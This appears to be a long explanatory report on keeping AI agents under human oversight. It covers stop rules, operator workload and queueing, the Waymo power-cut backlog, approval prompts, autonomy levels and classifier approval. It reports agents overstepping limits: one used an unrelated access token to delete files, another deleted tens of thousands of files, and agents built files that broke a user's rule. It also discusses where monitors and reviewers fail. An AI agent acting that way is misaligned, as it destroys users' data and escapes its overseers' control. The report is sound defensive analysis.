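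General-purpose agents are especially hard to cover because their tasks are open-ended. *ARGOS* (2026) points out that conventional hazard analysis of a robot starts from a fixed list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but users' instructions can create behaviour that isn't on the list. An agent with only 30 commands can combine them into 27,000 different sequences of three, not counting the choice of files to apply them to.

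Models also change. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applied STPA to AI tools that help with safety analysis and counted the on-call engineer among the controllers. The hazards it found included unlogged calls to the model and documents that come from different model versions without anyone noticing. An engineer who doesn't know that the model has changed may rely on experience that no longer applies.

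Interactions between parts create further failures. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are tightly coupled. The complexity keeps operators from understanding what is happening, and the tight coupling lets trouble spread before anyone can stop it. Perrow called these accidents "normal" because they result from the structure of the system. Adding a safety device can make matters worse if it adds more interactions.

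Williams and Yampolskiy contrast this with research on organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without major accidents. Such organisations train constantly, often in simulators, and let the people closest to a problem make decisions. Critics of Perrow also point out that "inevitable" means little without a timescale, since an accident expected once in 10,000 years may never happen during a plant's life. But a long safe period can create danger, because people gradually stop following procedures that seem unnecessary and are unprepared when they need those procedures.

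Car makers have a standard for failures of this kind, ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022). It covers hazards that arise because a driving system isn't good enough for a situation, even though nothing in it is broken. The standard sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous, and the "unknown unsafe" ones are the hardest to deal with. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), a manufacturer has to evaluate the risk from known scenarios explicitly and use statistical testing to show that the risk from unknown ones is low enough. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains that the standard also requires monitoring after release, when the manufacturer can check whether its risk estimate was right.

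Finding and fixing unknown scenarios works well if a few of them cause most of the danger. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) warns that the danger may instead be spread over a huge number of rare events. If 10,000 equally rare triggers cause all the crashes, a manufacturer that finds and fixes 100 of them has removed 1% of the risk. Finding enough of the rest may cost too much.

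### Estimating what is missing

Nobody can count unknown failures, but two simple calculations give an idea of how much danger remains. The first applies when a system has not failed at all. If each trial has the same probability *p* of failure, independent of the others, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

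> (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Suppose the server agent makes 2,880 changes in a shift and none is harmful. The upper bound on the failure rate is 3/2,880, or one harmful change in 960. The clean shift doesn't rule out a failure rate that would produce three harmful changes in the next shift. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million harmless changes, or nearly three years of daily shifts.

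The assumptions behind this calculation don't hold for AI agents. A new model may have a different failure rate, so strictly speaking the count starts again with each update. A company that changes models every 90 days would collect about 259,000 changes per version, so it could never get the bound below about one in 86,000. The changes are also not independent, because one misunderstanding can spoil a whole job. If the 2,880 changes belonged to 60 jobs, it would be safer to treat them as 60 trials, which gives an upper bound of 5% per job.

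The trials also have to resemble real use. None of the 95 failed runs in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* affected outside systems, which would put an upper bound of about 3% on the share of failures that do. But the agents worked in sandboxed test environments that gave them little opportunity to cause such harm, so the bound doesn't apply to agents with access to live servers.

Even if a system hasn't changed, a longer record of smooth operation does not always mean that the next day will be safer. Williams and Yampolskiy describe controllers that adjust their own settings and can run smoothly for a long time before suddenly starting to oscillate. During the calm period, the signals vary too little for the controller to keep its settings accurate, so the settings drift.

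The second calculation applies once a company has a record of incidents. Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed it from their wartime work on codebreaking:

> chance that the next incident is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / total number of incidents

If many kinds of failure have appeared only once, there are probably many more that have not appeared yet. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* sorted its 95 failures by the stage of work at which the fault began and the part of the system it first affected. Fifteen combinations occurred, five of them only once, so the next failure has about a 5/95, or 5.3%, chance of being a new combination. At that rate, the next 20 failures have about a two-in-three chance of including at least one new combination.

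The estimate depends on how finely the analyst sorts the incidents. The study also divided the same failures into seven broad types of cause, only one of which appeared just once, and this gives an estimate of 1.1%. An operator could reasonably count two incidents as the same kind if the same response would have stopped both. A new kind is then one that the existing procedures may not cover.

This estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same mixture as past ones, but a model update can suddenly change that mixture. It also leaves out incidents that nobody noticed. A company could still recalculate the estimate from recent incidents after each update, and a sharp rise would be a reason to restrict the agent until engineers had studied the new failures.

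### Treating symptoms before causes

Nuclear engineers faced the same problem after Three Mile Island. Until then, American reactor crews had separate emergency procedures for named events, such as a broken coolant pipe or a ruptured steam generator tube. They had to identify the event before choosing a procedure, so a wrong diagnosis led to the wrong actions. The Three Mile Island crew did not recognise the leak through the stuck valve, so they did not follow the procedure for a leak.

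After the accident, the NRC required plant owners to rewrite their emergency procedures around symptoms. In the version for Westinghouse reactors, the crew repeatedly checks six safety functions in order of priority:

1. The nuclear reaction has stopped.
2. Water is cooling the core.
3. The plant can carry the remaining heat away.
4. The reactor vessel is not under dangerous stress.
5. The containment building is sealed.
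6. The reactor holds the right amount of coolant.

Instrument readings give each function a colour from green to red. If a function turns red, the crew works to restore it at once, whatever they believe caused the problem. At Three Mile Island, the crew's instruments showed that the coolant was close to boiling. A symptom-based rule to keep the emergency water on until the coolant was well below its boiling point would have protected the core without anyone finding the valve.

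Crews that follow symptom-based procedures still diagnose specific events. The Westinghouse procedures include separate branches for these events, because a crew that knows which steam generator is leaking can isolate it. Symptom-based procedures also depend on working instruments. At Fukushima in 2011, the tsunami cut power to many instruments, and operators lost most of the readings they needed.

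The counterpart for AI is a stop rule that needs no diagnosis. For the server agent, a company could choose a few conditions that must always hold and decide in advance what to do if one appears to fail:

| What must remain true | Symptom | Immediate action |
|---|---|---|
| Every important file has a usable copy | The agent tries to delete a file with no tested backup | Block the deletion |
| Customers can use the service | The error rate doubles within ten minutes | Pause the agent and return to the previous version |
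| The agent stays within its task | It uses a password or server unrelated to the job | Pause the agent and withdraw its access |
| Somebody can see and stop it | The log goes silent | Pause the agent |

At PocketOS, the agent used an unrelated access token. That would have triggered the rule on credentials before anyone knew why the agent was trying to delete anything, but only software could have applied the rule in time.

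Server engineers already use some responses of this kind. In an STPA exercise at a USENIX (2025) conference, the on-call engineer's control action was to return a faulty service to its previous version, based on feedback such as error rates and customer complaints. Google's account of STPA training gives a similar order of priorities: detect the unsafe state, correct it automatically if possible, and otherwise alert the people "who are part of the system".

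There is some evidence that simple rules could catch many agent failures. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, an AI annotator judged that rules for ending stalled or looping runs would have caught 40% of 95 failures, compared with 33% for human review. These judgments concern past runs, and nobody has rerun the agents with the rules in place. Stopping a run is also not always enough. In 56 of the runs, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so returning the agent to an earlier state and letting it continue would have repeated the failure.

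Stop rules also miss faults with no measurable symptom, such as code that ignores refunds. Stopping can itself do damage, for example when the agent is halfway through moving a database, so the company should analyse the pause command as carefully as any other.

### How people handle the unfamiliar

Operators often do badly when a problem doesn't look the way it did in training, as the 737 MAX crews' difficulties suggest. In 2013, Stephen Casner and colleagues published an experiment in which 18 airline pilots dealt with three emergencies they regularly practised. The pilots responded appropriately and in much the same way when each emergency arose in the familiar training scenario, but their responses were less appropriate and varied widely when it came unexpectedly. They knew what to do, so they seem to have had trouble recognising the emergencies.

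People may also repeat an action that normally works. Leveson and Thomas describe a Tupolev airliner that landed in Moscow in 2012. After a soft touchdown in a crosswind, switches on the landing gear didn't register the aircraft's weight. This kept the thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust to slow an aircraft, from deploying. The pilots assumed the reversers had deployed as usual and increased engine power to stop sooner. The extra power accelerated the aircraft, which ran into a highway embankment.

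People have coped with failures that designers considered practically impossible. In 1989, the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and disabled all three hydraulic systems, leaving the pilots without normal flight controls. They had no procedure for this, but the crew found that they could steer by varying the power of the two remaining engines. An off-duty training captain travelling as a passenger worked the throttles. They reached Sioux City airport 44 minutes after the failure. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 184 of the 296 people on board survived.

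In 2010, an engine burst on a Qantas A380 and damaged so many systems that the crew spent about 50 minutes working through the warnings. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later explained that he had stopped concentrating on the failures and asked what still worked. This resembles the nuclear crews' check of safety functions, and it reduced a long list of faults to the question of whether the aircraft could land. The aircraft landed with all 469 people safe.

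Famous rescues don't show how often improvisation succeeds, because people remember them better than ordinary failures. Both crews also had advantages that a lone engineer with three minutes lacks. Their aircraft could stay in the air while they worked, extra pilots could help, and they could test the controls and see the result at once. Pausing the server agent would give the engineer time to call a colleague and try a repair on a copy of the files.

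## How many AI systems can one person watch?

So far the on-call engineer has watched a single agent. A company that runs hundreds of agents will want each engineer to watch many of them. The engineer may then be busy with one agent when another develops a fault, and the delay adds to the response time.

### How long a machine can be left alone

In 2003, Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich of Brigham Young University used the term "fan-out" for a simple estimate of how many robots one person can handle. The estimate depends on neglect time, which is how long a robot can work unattended before its performance becomes unacceptable, and interaction time, which is how long a person needs to get it working well again.

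> fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

An agent that works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention has a fan-out of 10. Ten such agents fill one person's time exactly only if they need attention one at a time. If the lengths of the working periods and interactions vary at random, sometimes several agents need help at once and sometimes none do. On average, the person is busy 83% of the time, and each agent waits about two minutes for its minute of attention.

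People also need time to notice that a machine needs attention and to recall what it was doing. Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell simulated one operator directing several drones and reported in 2008 that including these delays cut the predicted number of drones the operator could handle by up to 67%.

Neglect time is hard to define for a fault that is rare and sudden. A robot that slowly drifts off course gives its operator some time to correct it. The server agent might work perfectly for months and then delete the last copy of a file within three minutes, so an engineer who is the only safeguard has to check it more often than every three minutes, however well it usually performs.

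### How waiting grows

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, treats the operator as a server, like a cashier in a shop. The simplest model gives this formula for the average wait before the operator starts on a request:

> average wait = average handling time × busy share / (1 − busy share)

The busy share is the fraction of time the operator spends on requests, which is the arrival rate multiplied by the average handling time. If a request takes one minute on average, the results are:

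| Requests per hour | Busy share | Average wait | Chance that wait and handling exceed three minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 33% | 30 seconds | 14% |
| 40 | 67% | 2 minutes | 37% |
| 54 | 90% | 9 minutes | 74% |
| 57 | 95% | 19 minutes | 86% |
| 60 | 100% | Grows without limit | Approaches certainty |

Going from 40 requests an hour to 54 adds about a third to the work but more than quadruples the wait. The operator can't use quiet minutes to handle requests that haven't arrived yet, and a nearly full schedule leaves few spare minutes to clear a backlog. At 40 requests an hour, the operator is idle for a third of the time, which keeps the wait down to two minutes. A manager who sees that idle time might assign the operator more agents, which would lengthen the wait.

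The formula assumes a single operator who takes requests in order of arrival. It also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that none drop out, and that handling times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. If every request took exactly one minute, the average waits would be half as long.

The model also assumes that requests keep coming however long the queue gets. This fits agents that keep working while their alerts wait. Agents that stop until someone answers can't add more requests while they wait, so the queue can never be longer than the number of agents, but their work is delayed.

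### When every copy asks at once

Requests for help from copies of one AI model are unlikely to arrive independently. The copies have the same training and often the same instructions, so a situation that one can't handle will probably cause problems for the others. If a supplier changes the format of its invoices, every agent that processes them may need help the same morning.

If ten operators support 1,000 agents, and each agent needs a minute of help every two and a half hours on average, the team receives 400 requests an hour and each operator is busy two-thirds of the time. If the requests are independent, the average wait is only about three seconds, because one of the ten operators is usually free. If all 1,000 agents ask at the same moment, the average wait is about 50 minutes, even though the total work over two and a half hours is the same.

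Hiring operators in proportion to the number of agents therefore shortens the wait on ordinary days, but not when a shared problem makes the agents all request help at once. With ten times as many agents and operators, the average wait in that case would still be about 50 minutes.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put many traffic lights out. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and that a "concentrated spike" in confirmation requests created a backlog. Filings by Waymo and the city to California's utilities regulator give the timeline:

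| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| About 3:00 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5:00 p.m. | Requests rise well above normal, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 p.m. | The city dispatches an ambulance, which a stopped Waymo car delays by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its taxi service |
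| 6:00–8:00 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of incident reports |

In its filing, Waymo (2026) counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the category the regulator uses for cars that cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself, and staff or emergency workers had to retrieve the rest. Some of the stops resulted from ordinary congestion or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark signals, so the total overstates the effect of the queue.

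The city's records are also incomplete, because emergency workers had more urgent work than documenting stalled taxis. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Waymo knew of two cases in which emergency workers had moved its cars, while the city had documented at least four.

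City dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone line that Waymo provides for emergency services. They called it 31 times between about 3 and 8 p.m. and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, Waymo said at a later city hearing that the surge in requests had delayed answers on this line as well as answers to the cars. The surge had also helped to block the streets that dispatchers were trying to report.

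Stopped cars can also make the queue of requests harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so remote staff might have had to free particular cars first. A helper who sees each request as a separate problem can't work out the right order.

A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. Suppose an operator who can handle 60 requests an hour receives 120 an hour for one hour, then 40 an hour. The surge leaves a backlog of 60 requests, which shrinks by 20 an hour and takes three hours to clear. If the company had ended the surge after ten minutes, the backlog would have been ten requests and cleared in half an hour. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a whole area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests.

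Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the disruption looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. But the software contributed, because it contained the rule that made cars send requests to human operators. Waymo had introduced that rule as a precaution early on, when it had far fewer cars, and says it worked during smaller power cuts.

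### How many cars each remote helper covers

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives the clearest staffing figures. In February 2026, about 70 remote assistance staff were on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The 3,000 includes cars that were parked or charging, so each person covered fewer than 43 cars in service. *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) puts the fleet at 4,000 to 4,500 by October, so the ratio may have changed.

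Two Chinese operators also report growing ratios of vehicles to remote workers. Pony.ai went from 20 vehicles per worker to 30 within a year, according to GMT8 Press' *Pony.ai (PONY.US)*. KrASIA's *WeRide revenue surges on robotaxi growth but losses remain high* reports that WeRide improved its ratio fourfold in 2025, but gives no absolute figure.

None of these figures shows how many cars a person can watch. Waymo's helpers don't monitor cars continuously, so their workload depends on how often cars request help and how long each request takes to answer. In 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven American companies, including Waymo and Tesla, how often their cars request help, and all seven refused to answer (*Remote Back Seat Operators*).

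If each request takes a minute, 70 people can handle roughly 4,200 an hour. Waymo was providing about 2,400 rides an hour on average, so one request per ride would keep its staff busy 57% of the time, while two per ride would mean 4,800 requests an hour, more than they could handle. A car that asks for confirmation at several dark junctions can easily make more than two requests in a single ride.

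### Alarm limits in control rooms

Industrial plants have had to decide how many alarms one operator can handle. The best-known guidance is EEMUA 191, from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British-based industry body. The table compares its ratings for normal operation with the queue formula, assuming that each alarm takes four minutes to deal with:

| Average alarm rate | EEMUA's rating | Busy share | Average wait |
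|---|---|---|---|
| One every 10 minutes | Very likely to be acceptable | 40% | 2.7 minutes |
| One every 5 minutes | Manageable | 80% | 16 minutes |
| One every 2 minutes | Likely to be over-demanding | Over 100% | Grows without limit |

Many alarms take less than four minutes to handle, but operators also have other work to do. After a major upset, the guidance recommends no more than ten alarms in the first ten minutes. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds.

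Other fields far exceed the everyday limit of one alert every ten minutes. *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) cites a survey in which computer security teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day, or one every 19 seconds. The teams could not deal with 67% of them and considered 83% to be false alarms. Several analysts share that load, but a team would need about 31 people on duty at all times to stay within the limit. Intensive care nurses can face 350 alarms per bed per day, or one every four minutes from each patient. People who get this many alarms, most of them false, learn to ignore them, much as users learn to approve an agent's requests without reading them.

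### Better reviewers need to review less

A company can shorten the queue by having agents finish routine cases alone and sending only doubtful ones to people. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, calculated how many cases that leaves for reviewers. They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases, such as whether an intensive care patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system stated its confidence in its answer, and answers below a chosen threshold went to a person. The reliability of the whole is:

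> reliability = share accepted × accuracy of accepted answers + share reviewed × reviewers' success rate

Suppose the accepted answers are 80% accurate and the company wants 85% overall. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, they have to review half of the cases. If they are right 95% of the time, a third is enough. At 85% they have to review every case, and below that the company cannot reach its target.

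Chatrath and colleagues repeated their full analysis with five assumed success rates for reviewers and 31 reliability targets, the highest of which was 85%:

| Reviewers' assumed success rate | Average share of cases sent to people | Highest target met without sending every case |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76.3% | 77.5% |
| 85% | 65.1% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 53.0% | At least 85% |
| 95% | 44.6% | At least 85% |
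| 100% | 38.9% | At least 85% |

The success rates are assumptions, because no people reviewed these cases. The study uses 90% for its main results. That figure may be optimistic, since the cases that reach reviewers tend to be the hard ones, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it without checking it.

The table also leaves out how workload affects the reviewers. If overwork cut their success rate from 90% to 80%, the company would have to send them 44% more cases to meet the same range of targets. A lone reviewer who had been busy two-thirds of the time would then be busy 96% of the time. Under the queue formula, the average wait would rise from twice the length of a review to about 24 times. The extra work could also lower the success rate further.

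The share also depends on how well an AI system's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. That is why the two almost equally accurate systems mentioned earlier, both from this study, needed different amounts of review to reach the same target. Claude Sonnet 5, which needed less review, was more confident in the right answer about 68% of the time when given one right and one wrong answer, compared with 60% for GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated only five different levels of confidence across all its cases. In the half of the cases used to choose thresholds, it met the same target only with full review, so every case went to a person.

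A stricter definition of success also gives people more work. When correct answers that the agent reached by a seriously flawed process counted as failures, the average share sent to people rose from 53.0% to 69.8%.

### Sending less work to a busy operator

Most systems that route work to people do so based only on how risky or uncertain each case is. Conklin and colleagues propose also considering how busy the operator is. In their example, a submarine sailor who helps track nearby vessels and plan the use of weapons would also watch for attacks on a network of nearly a thousand devices.

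The system would estimate the sailor's workload from data the vessel already records, since body sensors are impractical on a submarine. More than 15 tracked contacts, three or more manoeuvres in the past hour or a torpedo in the water would each indicate a high load. The system would then handle more of the minor alerts itself and show the sailor only the riskiest step of an AI's reasoning. When communications allowed, it could also pass an ambiguous alert to specialists on shore.

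One objection is that this would hide alerts just when an attack could do the most damage. Conklin and colleagues respond by estimating the vessel's exposure to attack separately. If its external connections are active, the system lowers the threshold for showing an alert, even if the sailor is busy. That protects against missing an attack, but a busy sailor may still get more alerts than they can handle. The system would also record every hidden alert and regularly require the sailor to review some cases, so that they don't trust it blindly.

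There is no evidence yet that the method works. Conklin and colleagues have not tested it on operators, and they call their central claim "a falsifiable hypothesis rather than a result". The thresholds for contacts and manoeuvres are also provisional. Researchers could test the method fairly by planting the same faults during busy and quiet watches and checking whether the estimated load predicts which ones operators miss. For remote helpers who mainly answer requests, queue length is a simpler measure of load, and a company can record it without guessing at anyone's state of mind.

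## How can a system be designed for the operator it really has?

A designer can change the on-call engineer's job to suit a person who is sometimes slow, tired or busy, but cannot make that person immune to boredom or overload. Some changes give the engineer more time before harm becomes permanent. Others reduce what the engineer has to check, or preserve the engineer's ability to check it.

### Buying time

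Making actions reversible probably helps most, because an operator who arrives late can still undo them. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) reports tests of YoloFS, a system in which an agent runs commands without approval but can undo its own changes. The agent undid something in 66 of 102 dangerous runs, and only three of those 66 ended in harm, compared with 33 of the 36 runs in which it undid nothing. The agent chose when to undo, so the comparison partly reflects whether it noticed the danger. Overall, 35% of the runs ended in harm, which suggests that an undo function is of little use until somebody notices the mistake.

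The company can delay irreversible actions. In the earlier example, the engineer responded within eleven minutes 99% of the time. If the system held every deletion for 15 minutes, about four minutes would remain for monitoring lag and for the cancellation to take effect. The engineer also has to know that a deletion is pending. Google's weeks-long hold on a harmful quota change failed because nobody received a notice.

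A staged release applies a change to a few machines first and waits before continuing. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike had not staged that type of update, and said afterwards that it would. Staging works best for faults that appear quickly and often. If a fault affects one server in 100, a trial on ten servers has a 10% chance of revealing it, and a trial on 100 has a 63% chance.

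Rate limits cap the damage an agent can do before anyone responds. With a limit of 100 deletions an hour, the agent that reportedly deleted 55,550 files in 103 seconds would have deleted only 100 in that time. A legitimate clean-up of that size would take weeks under the same limit, so someone needs the authority to raise it for a particular job.

The designer also has to decide what happens when no operator answers. When Claude Code runs with no user present, it shuts itself down if its safety check blocks too many actions. Stopping is a good default for one coding agent, but a designer has to consider what happens if every copy of a system stops at once. During the San Francisco power cut, many Waymo cars blocked streets while they waited for answers.

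### Asking less often and more clearly

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt didn't explain well enough what the command would do. For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows every command in the script.

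Better prompts can help. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, describe a user who tells an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file. The user has permitted both the tool and the recipient, but the agent built the file from raw invoices, so sending it would break the user's rule. In their experiment, 80 volunteers each saw one type of prompt and judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe:

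| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact command | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The command, the user's rule and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Organising it around the consequence may have helped further. After adjustment, this reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the difference could be due to chance (95% credible interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more). Volunteers would probably have caught a smaller share of unsafe requests if these had been as rare as they are in ordinary work.

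The most informative prompts took at least twice as long to answer as the short description. An engineer who spent 33 seconds on each of the server agent's 2,880 changes would need more than 26 hours to review one eight-hour shift, so the company can use such prompts for only a few of the changes.

An organisation can reduce the number of approval requests by deciding in advance what the agent may do without asking. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Ghanem (2026) calls this set of permitted actions an action envelope. An accountable person sets the envelope, and every action in it must be reversible within a time the organisation can tolerate. Actions outside it wait for approval, and the agent may not take any that cannot wait.

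*PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes an envelope used on a scientific computing platform. Agents can freely edit files in the user's workflow and data folders, but must ask before writing elsewhere in the user's home directory or submitting a computing job. A write elsewhere could change the agent's own permissions and so enlarge its envelope. The developers have not given any type of action full autonomy.

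As the invoice example shows, an envelope can permit every step an agent takes even when the combination is not permitted. Hossain and colleagues address this weakness with software that records which files the agent used to make each new file. The software detected 89.2% of 120 violations, and when it could block actions, it cut unsafe outcomes for one agent from 43.3% to 5.0%.

Approving a whole plan also replaces many small questions with a larger one, which people may consider more carefully. But the plan restricts the agent only if software checks each action against it. Some products combine several of these methods. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's Operator agent asks the user before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires the user to watch it on sensitive sites such as email, and refuses some high-risk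 tasks.

People often disagree about which actions an agent should ask about. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers who labelled 125 agent actions as risky or safe agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. So a company that leaves the decision to whoever is on duty will get inconsistent protection.

Checking everything is also unpleasant work. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI's marks on 82 test answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they focused on borderline cases or the kinds of error they expected from the AI.

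### Keeping people able to check

Many countries require airports to show baggage screeners false threats while they work. Threat image projection adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the X-ray of a real passenger's bag, and a screener who spots it then learns that it was false. Airports use the results to identify screeners who need more training.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or grouped in the middle, helped students find more of the targets in the original 250. The effect was large, accounting for about a quarter of the relevant variation in detection (partial eta squared 0.248),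 and false alarms stayed below 2.2%.

In the scattered version, every added display contained a T, which raised the overall share from 10% to 25%. Later experiments suggested that the benefit came from this higher frequency rather than the feedback, and that it was mostly limited to targets resembling the planted ones. Realism is a problem at airports too. Screeners judged that 24% of the false threat images in a representative sample had visible artefacts, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*

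A company that plants only reckless deletions may therefore do little to help its engineers notice code that ignores refunds. Planted faults would also take up the engineers' time, since the company would have to plant 29 a shift to make just 1% of the server agent's changes faulty. Still, some easier remedies have failed. Becker and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed just as many rare targets even when researchers showed them which parts of an image they hadn't looked at.

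A system can also have people record their own judgment before they see the machine's answer. In a 2021 experiment with 199 participants, Zana Buçinca and colleagues compared designs that made people think first with ordinary AI explanations. The think-first designs reduced overreliance on the AI, but participants gave the lowest ratings to those that reduced it most. An engineer could, for example, decide whether a deletion is acceptable before reading the agent's reasons for it.

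The evidence for rotation, unaided practice and drills is more indirect:

- Rotation. The benefit of breaks in Mackworth's clock experiments supports changing operators during a long watch, though each change requires a careful handover.
- Unaided practice. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends keeping some decisions for people. In the earlier example, reserving one in ten of the agent's faults for the engineer would raise the engineer's practice from four faults a year to about 24. Nobody has established how much practice is enough, and the colonoscopy studies disagree about how quickly skills fade.
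- Drills. Casner's experiment with airline pilots suggests that drills should vary and sometimes come without warning.

### Matching autonomy to the action

Ghanem's framework, published in July 2026, helps an organisation decide which of an agent's actions need a person. It was designed for software security and rates each action on five properties:

- Consequence is how much harm a wrong action would do.
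- Reversibility is whether, and how quickly, someone can undo it.
- Time-criticality is whether the decision must come faster than a competent person can review it.
- Verifiability is whether a check independent of the agent exists.
- Adversarial exposure is whether an attacker could influence the information behind the action, or whether the action changes the AI system or its safeguards.

These ratings determine the highest level of autonomy allowed. Level 0, at which a person does the work, is below the four levels in the table.

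| Level | Arrangement | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The agent acts and people may learn of it afterwards | Reversible, low consequence, verifiable and low exposure |
| 3 | The agent acts within an envelope and a person can stop it | Reversible or verifiable, and too urgent for review; or only one level 4 condition missing |
| 2 | A person approves each action | High consequence or hard to reverse, with time for review |
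| 1 | The agent advises and a person acts | Not verifiable, and either high consequence or high exposure |

Some decisions always belong to people, such as changing an envelope, switching off a safeguard or replacing the model.

The server agent's work includes both restarting crashed programs and permanently deleting old data. The framework treats them very differently:

| Property | Restart a crashed program | Permanently delete old data |
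|---|---|---|
| Consequence | Low: a short interruption | High: the data may be the only copy |
| Reversibility | High | None |
| Time-criticality | High: customers are waiting | Low: the disk fills over days |
| Verifiability | High: a separate program tests the service | Partial: a test restore checks the backup, but not whether anyone needs the data |
| Adversarial exposure | Low | Low |
| Highest level | 4 | 2 or 1 |

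If the crashed program handled payments, a bad restart could have serious consequences, so the restart would no longer meet one of the level 4 conditions and would drop to level 3. The deletion is harder to classify because, if the company considers it unverifiable, it meets the conditions for both level 2 and level 1. The framework has no explicit rule for choosing between them, but the lower level is safer.

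A design change can also change the level an action needs. If the agent moves old data to a holding area for 30 days, the company can reverse the move and the consequences are small, so level 3 is enough. A person still needs to review the final deletion. If 1% of the agent's changes were final deletions and each took four minutes to review, the engineer would spend about two hours of the shift on them.

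Human review has conditions of its own. Ghanem gives each a measurable indicator, so that a company can tell when its reviewers are no longer a safeguard:

| Condition | Indicator |
|---|---|
| Competence | Share of planted faults caught without AI help |
| Enough time | Typical review time compared with the time available; length of the queue |
| Enough information | Decision records with missing evidence |
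| Judgment before the machine's verdict | Share of decisions with an earlier recorded judgment; rate of disagreement |
| Vigilance | Planted-fault catch rate over time; refusals compared with the agent's error rate |
| Independence from the developers | Reporting lines and conflicts of interest |
| Authority to halt | Time to stop the system in drills |

If 2% of an agent's requests are wrong, an engineer who has approved the last 500 has probably missed about ten. The framework has not been tested, and each organisation sets its own thresholds for "low" and "high", so two companies could assign the same action to different levels.

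### Should software do the approving?

Anthropic responded to approval fatigue by removing most permission prompts. In August 2026, it made automated approval the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) records that a later version made it the default on every plan.

The agent can read files and edit those in its project without a check. Most riskier actions, such as shell commands, go to a classifier that runs on another Claude model. The classifier makes a quick decision, then reasons at length about any action it has flagged. Anthropic published error rates for both stages:

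| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Real cases of overreach missed |
|---|---|---|
| Quick decision alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

If the classifier reviewed all 2,880 of the server agent's changes, the quick decision alone would wrongly block about 245 of them, and both stages together about 12. Anthropic accepted more than twice as many misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

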